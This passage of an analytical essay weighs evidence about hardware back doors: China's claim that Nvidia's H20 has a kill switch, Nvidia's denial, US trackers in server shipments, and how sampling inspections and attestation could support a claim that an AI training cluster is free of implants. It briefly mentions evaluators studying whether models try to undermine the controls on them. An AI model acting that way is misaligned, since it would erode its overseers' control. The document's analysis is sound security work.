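Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the full statement by the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC wrote that unnamed people had exposed serious security problems in Nvidia's chips, but it did not specify the problems. It also wrote that American lawmakers wanted tracking features on exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". It did not describe any test of an H20, any command that would switch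 one off, or any suspicious network traffic.

Nvidia could build such features, but that doesn't show that it put them in the H20, just as Trammell Hudson's working implant didn't show that anyone had altered Elemental's servers. The lawmakers' proposals are slight evidence that the chips lacked these features, since lawmakers would hardly demand a feature they believed the chips already had. But the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before, had suggested using "new and existing location verification features". The word "existing" slightly supports the CAC's claim, although it could refer to ordinary software.

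The claim became more definite as others repeated it. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) says the regulator "asserted" that the H20 had a back door because of technologies built into the chip. Pan Helin, an adviser to a Chinese ministry, was more careful. His comment in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) begins, "If Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

The CAC may have had evidence that it did not publish. Chinese law lets regulators summon a company when they discover significant security risks, and a summons is not a penalty. However, the CAC had less reason for secrecy than the FBI would have had in the Supermicro case. If its engineers had found a command that disabled an H20, publishing it would have let every owner repeat the test and badly embarrassed the US government. No such test is publicly known sixteen months later, which is moderate evidence that the CAC had not found such a command,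 although it could have kept a discovery secret in order to use it.

China stood to gain from the suspicion even without proof. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had advised people in sensitive posts to use domestic chips. By 12 August, the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The CAC might well have summoned Nvidia whether or not the chip had a back door, so the summons has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

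### What Nvidia denied, and what it could know

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, went further, writing in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware."

This denial is broader than the Supermicro denials, in which companies mostly said they had never found anything. It covers every Nvidia chip and does not depend on what anyone has looked for. Nvidia is also in a better position to speak about the H20 than Apple was about boards it had bought, because any Nvidia managers who had ordered a remote shutdown feature would know about it.

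Nvidia would not necessarily know about a change made by a single engineer or by someone at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chip, so Reber's statement that "There are no back doors" goes beyond what Nvidia could have verified. He also didn't define a back door. In the ProASIC3 dispute, the maker denied that its chip had one but described a privileged test facility that gave researchers much the same access. Nvidia's denial would have been more useful if it had listed the H20's undocumented test functions and said who can activate them.

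Nvidia's denial could also be a deliberate lie. If an American agency had secretly required a shutdown feature, Nvidia would have been under strong pressure to deny it, as Crypto AG's chief executive did when he was accused. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) mentions that Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official. That is a common background for a corporate security chief, though suspicious readers in Beijing may count it against him.

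### What a laboratory could check

Reber wrote that good security requires "independent validation", but he cited none for the H20. The outside programmes on NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* page include customs and cargo-security schemes, which don't concern a chip's circuits. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* describes a closer example, the successful evaluation of a chip from the same generation as the H20 under FIPS 140-3, an American government standard. Evaluators check how a product protects cryptographic keys and data, but they do not search the whole chip for undeclared functions.

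Anyone with doubts could buy an H20 and test it, as with the ProASIC3 and the ESP32, because if Nvidia had added a back door, it would presumably be in every H20, or at least in large batches.

A laboratory could start by monitoring the traffic of H20 servers, since a GPU normally reaches the outside world through its host server. It could then look for undocumented commands, as the ProASIC3 researchers did, and study the chip's drivers and firmware. These tests would have a good chance of finding a carelessly designed or widely used feature, but could easily miss a shutdown command that needs a long secret key. To examine the firmware thoroughly, the laboratory would want Nvidia's source code, which Nvidia could let it read under supervision, as Huawei did in Britain.

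Opening the H20 chip to inspect it would be much harder. Its silicon covers about 800 square millimetres, and imaging that area at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip would take more than three years. The H20's features are also much smaller than those on the 28 nm chip.

### Location checks, disclosed and hidden

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring location checks on export-controlled AI chips. Representative Bill Foster proposed a similar bill that month, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). Both wanted to catch smugglers, but their proposals also gave the CAC its most concrete reason for suspicion. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry about what a future American law might require, even if the H20 had no location-checking feature.

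Nvidia therefore had to answer two governments. In much of his post, Reber argued against American proposals for kill switches, which he called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He distinguished such hardwired controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user", like the function that finds a lost phone.

That distinction has two parts, which Nvidia's later decisions separated. A control can be disclosed or hidden, and it can be voluntary or compulsory. Buyers can monitor a control, or refuse to buy the product, only if they know the control exists. The seller can still misuse a disclosed control, and hackers can still attack it.

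In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data centres monitor their GPUs and which Nvidia described as "Opt-In". Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, reported that the software could track the chips' location and that Nvidia again denied having a kill switch. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs.

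The software has two relevant parts. The first sends Nvidia data about the server, and anyone can read this part's source code. According to the Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026), Nvidia says it can only read data and cannot switch a GPU off. The second is cryptographic attestation, in which the GPU signs a report on its own condition and Nvidia compares the report with known good values.

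Nvidia has not published exactly how it locates a chip, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the server is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in Beijing. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the server is, because congestion can also delay a reply from nearby.

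This method works only if the answer comes from the chip being checked. Without a signature from that chip, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a GPU in Beijing. SecurityLab notes that attestation is available for Nvidia's two newest generations but not for Hopper, so the method would be weaker for the H20, the Hopper chip that started the dispute.

Fleet Intelligence is disclosed software, not a secret circuit, so it doesn't contradict Reber's denial, but it weakens his reassurance that such features are optional. A neocloud that objects to reporting its location to an American company now has a legitimate complaint, without having to prove that anyone hid anything.

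### The trackers in the server shipments

Reuters published its story about trackers on 13 August 2025, and Maritime Professional carried the text as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Two unnamed people with direct knowledge said that US authorities had hidden trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. Five more people in the AI server supply chain knew of the practice. They said the trackers were usually in the packaging, but did not know who had put them there or at what point in the journey.

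Two of the five described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and even the servers. Another had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Some of the trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Reuters did not say that its reporters had seen the images.

Only a tracker inside a server would count as a hardware implant, but one with its own battery and radio can report the server's location without being able to read its data. The claim that a server contains a tracker is much easier to check than Bloomberg's, because anyone who opens the case can recognise a tracker the size of a phone.

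The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not respond. Dell said it was "not aware" of a government programme to place trackers in its shipments, which is compatible with the story because one source said agents sometimes install trackers without telling the company. Supermicro said it does not disclose its security practices. Nvidia declined to comment at first, but a later version of the story, The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), quotes it as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," though nobody had accused it of doing so.

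Two documents make the story more believable. One is a court decision, found by Reuters, that describes how US customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport in 1985 and installed a tracker under a search warrant. The other is an August 2025 affidavit in the US Department of Justice's case against two people accused of illegally exporting GPUs to China. It includes a message in which an alleged accomplice told one of them to check some servers for a tracker and "look for it carefully". The two were arrested before Reuters published its story, so the story did not prompt the warning. The message shows that people in the trade feared trackers, but not that the servers contained one.

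Later court papers describe in detail how agents investigate smuggling, but none is known to have confirmed the trackers. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit by a Commerce Department agent, says investigators received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited and saw people relabelling them, and the department then took the pallets away. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives a similar account and identifies a logistics company's representative as the source. Neither agent credits a tracker with finding the pallets. But Fox says he has not included everything he knows, so his account is hardly evidence against trackers in other cases.

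No official confirmation is publicly known as of December 2026. A trial could still provide it, because prosecutors who rely on a tracker's data may have to explain how agents obtained that data.

heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* suggested that there might have been something to China's suspicions after all. The story does show that American agencies may be willing to tamper with AI hardware. But agents who could ask an Nvidia chip where it was would have less need to hide a tracker in its box. As evidence about the H20, the story therefore points in both directions. It also concerns interdiction by the police, whereas the CAC's suspicion was about the chip's design.

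### The same standard for either country

| | Supermicro boards | H20 chip | Server trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | Bloomberg, citing mostly unnamed sources | Chinese regulator | Reuters, citing unnamed sources |
| Accused | Chinese operatives | Nvidia and, by implication, the US government | US authorities |
| Reply | Supermicro, Apple and Amazon deny it | Nvidia denies it | Agencies silent; Dell "not aware" |
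| Object to examine | No known altered board | Any H20 | Trackers that resellers reportedly removed |
| Accuser's possible gain | A major exclusive | Less reliance on American chips | A major exclusive |
| Accused side's possible gain | Sales and reputation for the companies; secrecy for the operatives | Sales in China | Secrecy for investigations |

The tracker allegation is the most believable of the three because police have used trackers on exports for decades, the devices are cheap, and the sources include both people who know about the operation and people who handle the servers. These sources could have heard the same rumour, but they are less likely than a group of national security officials to have shared one briefing. This ranking does not assume that the United States is more likely to be guilty.

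Suppose two claims each have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. If a reader initially gave the first claim a 50 per cent chance and the second a 2 per cent chance, the evidence raises those probabilities to about 91 and 17 per cent, even though the reader weighed it the same way in both cases. The starting probabilities should come from what is known about each method and who has used it, and a country's record can properly affect them. The leaked NSA documents, for example, make American interdiction more believable, but they give much less support to a claim that an American company built a kill switch into a chip.

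A reader can check for bias by swapping the countries. Suppose an American regulator had summoned Huawei because Chinese legislators wanted trackers in exported chips and unnamed experts thought Huawei could build them. Few American engineers would call that proof of a back door, and the same evidence is no stronger against Nvidia. Similarly, someone who thinks Reber's post settled the H20 question should accept the same three sentences from Huawei as settling a question about its chips.

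## What evidence could support a claim that an AI cluster is clean?

Nvidia's denial concerned the design of its chips, but a company that trains AI models also needs to know whether anyone has altered the particular machines it uses. These machines form a cluster, thousands of servers wired together to work on the same model. The chips that do most of the computing, usually GPUs, are called accelerators. A clean claim is a public statement that a cluster contains no implants.

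No major AI developer or cloud provider is known to have claimed that a cluster is entirely free of implants. If one did, its inspectors could support only the weaker claim that probably no more than a certain number of servers carry the kinds of implant the inspectors know how to find.

### What developers say about their hardware

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains in some detail how the company protects its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who attack indiscriminately. It put "nation-state attackers", sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state out of scope. Anyone able to do what Bloomberg alleged would be in the excluded group.

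Anthropic did consider surveillance implants, but in connection with intruders who break into offices. Its examples of supply chain attacks were corrupted software libraries and programming tools, and attacks on cloud providers. The hardware measures it named were "procurement from a restricted list of vetted vendors and managed laptop configurations". Vetting a vendor is sensible, but it does not show whether someone tampered with a server at the vendor's factory or on the way to the customer. Apple and Elemental had bought their servers from an established American company.

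Anthropic's policy page still includes an earlier list of planned safeguards, dated October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic planned to buy "employee endpoints" (devices such as laptops) directly from vetted manufacturers to secure the chain of custody. It also planned to sweep its premises regularly for surveillance equipment. A sweep can find a hidden microphone or transmitter, but would probably miss a chip that sends data through the server's own network connection.

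Anthropic comes closest to claiming that a cluster is clean in its security standard, which calls for measures to "ensure only trusted code and hardware is used". This is an aim, and "trusted" may mean only that the hardware came from an approved supplier. Anthropic also wrote that it was "not declaring that we have achieved total assurance" against the threats it had considered.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly "SL4", a level at which the research organisation RAND expects a system to withstand most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". It has started research on defending against the best-resourced attackers,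 which suggests it does not think it can reliably stop them yet.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies twelve developers that have published such policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies are meant to keep risks from advanced models acceptable, but a developer can publish one without disclosing whether anyone has ever opened its servers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI are not known to have publicly said that their clusters are free of implants.

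Many developers rent servers from cloud providers, so they couldn't easily check the hardware themselves. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include code review, integrity verification and penetration testing (simulated attacks by hired experts), but not inspecting circuit boards. A developer that declared a rented cluster clean would probably be repeating what the cloud provider had told it, much as Britain's cyber agency relied on the assessments by Apple and AWS.

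Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which would help even if some servers contained implants. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If an implant could send out only 1 megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, stealing the whole model would take about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take more than six years. The limit is less useful against an implant that steals passwords, which are tiny, or one that has its own radio. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary.

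### "We found nothing" and "there is nothing"

An operator that has never opened a server can truthfully say "we found nothing," so the statement is only as informative as the search behind it. The same is true of the Supermicro denials.

Saying that a cluster is clean is a much stronger claim than saying that an inspection found nothing. No inspection can establish that a cluster is clean, because every method misses some alterations. Anyone who says it is clean is relying partly on trust in suppliers and staff.

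A statement such as "We opened 300 servers, chosen at random, compared their boards with reference boards and found no unexplained parts" is more useful than either. It is narrow enough to be true, and a reader can work out what it implies. It would also be easier to expose if it were false, because the inspectors would know if they had opened only 30. Supermicro's account of the Nardello audit lacked this kind of detail.

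### How many servers would inspectors have to open?

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, and inspectors choose 300 of the servers at random. Assume for now that they find every implant in the servers they open. Each server has a 2.4 per cent chance of being chosen, so an altered server has a 97.6 per cent chance of being missed. If ten servers are altered, the inspectors have about a 78 per cent chance (0.976^10) of missing all ten and only about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one.

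If 125 servers are altered, which is 1 per cent of the cluster, inspectors who sample 300 have just under a 5 per cent chance of missing them all, and the chance is smaller if more are altered. So if they find nothing, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 125 servers are altered. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the cluster is nearly clean, because that also depends on how likely tampering was to begin with.

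A shortcut is to divide three by the number of servers inspected. For 300 servers, this gives 1 per cent in any large cluster, but 1 per cent of a cluster ten times the size would be 1,250 servers.

Inspectors do miss things, so the general formula needs a detection rate. Let N be the number of servers in the cluster, n the number inspected, D the number altered, and p the probability that an inspector who opens an altered server notices the alteration. Then:

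probability of missing every altered server ≈ (1 − pn/N)^D

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered server, the inspectors need a sample of about:

n ≈ (N/p) × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

For ten altered servers, this gives about 3,240 inspections if detection is perfect, and about 4,050 if each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of catching an implant.

| Altered servers | Chance that 300 perfect inspections catch one | Inspections for a 95% chance, perfect detection | Inspections for a 95% chance, 80% detection |
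|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 11,875 | Impossible |
| 10 | 22% | 3,240 | 4,050 |
| 50 | 70% | 730 | 910 |
| 125 | 95% | 295 | 370 |

The top right entry is "impossible" because opening every server once gives only an 80 per cent chance of finding the single altered one. A second round of inspections would raise this to 96 per cent if its misses were independent of the first round's, but would add nothing if both rounds used a method that cannot detect that kind of implant.

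A small, clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering but poor evidence against a few altered machines. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that 125 servers are altered and a 95 per cent chance that none are. A clean sample of 300 servers should lower that 5 per cent chance to about 0.25 per cent. If the reader instead thought there was a 5 per cent chance that ten servers were altered, the same sample would lower it only to about 4 per cent.

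An operator spending billions on a cluster could probably afford to inspect a sample of 4,050 servers. If each inspection takes one technician four hours, the work comes to 16,200 hours, or about nine years of one person's working time. Taking each server offline for four hours would lose the equivalent of about 1.3 hours of the cluster's total output. These are guesses, and X-raying every board would take longer.

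### Why a clean sample can mean less than it seems

A random sample has the same chance of catching ten altered servers wherever in the cluster the attackers put them. But attackers who can choose their targets may need to alter only the few servers that store the finished model or that administrators use to control the rest, so knowing that fewer than 125 servers are altered is not very reassuring. The operator should inspect all of these critical servers and sample only the others.

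Technicians also have to select servers individually at random. Suppose they find it easier to inspect whole racks of five, and choose 60 of the 2,500 racks at random. They still open 300 servers, but if the ten altered servers arrived together and fill two racks, the chance of finding at least one of them drops from 22 per cent to about 5 per cent.

A cluster also includes network switches, storage, power supplies and cooling equipment. A clean sample of servers is no evidence about those parts, and one altered switch could expose the traffic of many servers.

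The result also goes out of date. If technicians replace a part in 1 per cent of the servers each month, about 1,400 of the 12,500 will have at least one new part after a year. Servers also leave for repair and come back. To keep the claim current, the operator would need to sample replacement parts as they arrive and record every part that goes in or out.

The inspectors should choose the servers themselves and seal them as soon as they announce the choice, so that nobody inside the company can remove an implant before the inspection.

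The detection rate is the hardest number to get right. Inspectors can estimate it with blinded controls. If they find 8 of 10 planted parts, their best estimate is 80 per cent, but with so few controls the true rate could plausibly be as low as 49 per cent. At that rate, they would have to inspect almost 6,600 servers for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten implants, compared with 4,050 at 80 per cent. Finding 80 of 100 planted parts would make a rate below about 72 per cent unlikely.

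An estimate like this also applies only to the kinds of alteration included in the controls. For changes inside a chip, the detection rate may be close to zero, and the formula then gives a nearly 100 per cent chance of missing every altered server, however many servers the inspectors open. Imaging chips is slow and destructive, so an operator realistically has to exclude altered silicon from its claim.

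If inspectors wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean servers, they will flag about 200 in a sample of 4,050. "We found nothing" would then mean that someone investigated all the flagged servers and cleared them. Readers need to know how many servers were flagged and who cleared them.

### What remote attestation can show

Operators can check software much faster than hardware by using remote attestation, which relies on signed reports like those Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses to check GPUs. A security chip, or a protected part of the processor, holds a secret key. As the machine starts, each piece of code computes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and the security chip records the fingerprints. The operator sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The operator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with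 known good values. The random number prevents a compromised machine from reusing an old report.

A valid report is strong evidence that the expected firmware was present when the chip recorded it. The operator can collect reports from all 12,500 servers every time they start, so this method would probably detect a BIOS that an intruder had rewritten on even one of them. Like a direct comparison with the maker's firmware, it would miss malicious code in the official version.

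Attestation reveals much less about added parts, because the report covers only what the security chip measures. A part that quietly copies data from a wire would not normally appear in it. Whether an implant like Trammell Hudson's would appear depends on how the machine takes its measurements. If the BMC fingerprints the code it receives and then runs that same copy, the implant's changes will show. If another chip reads the memory first and the implant alters only what the BMC reads later, the report will look normal while the BMC runs the attacker's code.

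Attackers might also steal the secret key, perhaps with a device attached to the wires between the processor and its memory. They could then forge reports from the machine.

Reports from one component are also poor evidence about its neighbours, since a healthy GPU can sit in a server whose BMC is compromised.

Attestation can still help inspectors choose which servers to open. If each processor and GPU has its own key, an operator can detect a swap that doesn't match any recorded repair and have that server inspected. The operator then has a shallow check on every machine and a thorough one on a few thousand. A company that reports "100 per cent of servers passed attestation" has good evidence about the servers' firmware but very little about hidden listening devices, because a server containing one is about as likely to pass as a server without one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

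### May the new outside evaluators open a server?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The published arrangements cover the behaviour of AI models and the companies' safety practices, but not hardware inspection, which either company could have requested.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wrote that evaluators need expertise in assessing what frontier models can do and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator can meet both conditions and still lack the skills to inspect hardware, such as reading an X-ray of a circuit board.

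The six members of the METR team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and model architecture. The evaluators could presumably ask colleagues whether anyone inspects the servers and read any inspection records. That would be worth doing, but it is different from choosing a server and opening it, especially if the server belongs to a cloud provider.

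OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on access that lists model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. The quoted passage does not mention servers or purchasing records.

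The individual projects support the same conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people studied whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is to study misbehaviour during a large training run, and Goodfire is to examine the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

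These evaluators' work is therefore not evidence about implants, and a company should not cite their presence to support a claim that its cluster is clean. The same goes for most security certificates. Anthropic holds several, including ISO 27001, for which auditors check that a company manages security systematically but do not normally take servers apart.

Still, the agreements contain useful rules for publishing a hardware inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose this because its agreement let it report any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Apollo Research can likewise explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. A hardware inspector should have the same right, because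 a clean claim means little if the operator has removed the sample size or the detection rate.

Operators have good commercial and security reasons for secrecy. Anthropic counts information about its computing as commercially sensitive. In its public safety roadmap, it explains that it redacts the document partly to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". For example, an attacker who learned that inspectors never X-ray boards would know to hide an implant between a board's layers.

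An operator can publish useful inspection results without revealing how many servers its cluster contains. If it reports only that inspectors opened 300 servers and found none altered, readers can work out that fewer than about 1 per cent of the cluster's servers are likely to be altered. If it instead reports only that inspectors opened 2.4 per cent of the cluster, readers can work out the chance that they would have caught at least one of ten altered servers. Publishing both figures would reveal the cluster's size.

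The method is harder to keep secret, since readers need it to judge the detection rate. An operator could give the full method to an outside inspector and publish only the broad types of alteration tested, with the detection rate for each. Readers would then have to trust the inspector about the unpublished details.

### What happens if the claim is false?

A false claim could violate California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Developers that break the commitments in their frameworks "face monetary penalties", as Anthropic put it when endorsing the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

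SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading AI company. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights, so the law could apply to a false claim that a cluster is clean if the claim were part of that account. The law probably would not cover the same claim in a cloud provider's sales brochure.

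Other American laws could apply to the brochure. The Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. A provider that promised customers "no implants" without inspecting anything could therefore face FTC action even if its servers were clean, although the first sanction is often an order to stop making the claim. If the provider is publicly listed, its investors could sue too. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly or recklessly makes false claims to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's losses.

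All these laws are easier to enforce against a false account of an inspection than against a false claim that there are no implants. A prosecutor could disprove "we opened 4,050 servers" with just the laboratory's records or a witness from the inspection. Disproving a claim that there are no implants would require finding an implant, and the Supermicro case shows how rarely anyone can produce one. The legal risk therefore gives readers more reason to believe a detailed account of an inspection than a general denial.

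### A statement that the evidence could support

Here is a clean claim that an operator could defend, with invented figures for the cluster of 12,500 servers:

> On 1 March 2027 this cluster contained 12,500 servers with 100,000 accelerators. An outside laboratory chose 4,050 servers at random from the full inventory, without telling us in advance which ones, and sealed them the same day. Between 1 March and 30 April, it opened each server, photographed every circuit board and compared the photographs with the makers' design files and with reference boards from three production runs. It X-rayed any part it could not identify, and compared the BIOS and BMC firmware with the makers' versions. To measure the detection rate, a separate contractor added harmless parts to 100 more servers and mixed them in with the sample. The laboratory found 80 of the 100. In the other servers it found no unauthorised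 parts. It recorded 214 differences from the design files or reference boards, and traced all of them to documented revisions, substitute components or repairs. If ten servers had contained added parts of the kinds tested, the laboratory would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This result does not rule out added parts in fewer than ten servers. It also does not cover changes inside chips, parts hidden between the layers of a board, malicious code in the makers' official firmware, or anything installed or altered after a server's inspection. Network switches, storage, and power and cooling equipment were not inspected. We paid for the inspection. The laboratory has no other financial interest in our company, and it decided what to publish. We asked for one redaction, the location of the data centre, and the laboratory agrees that this does not affect its conclusions.
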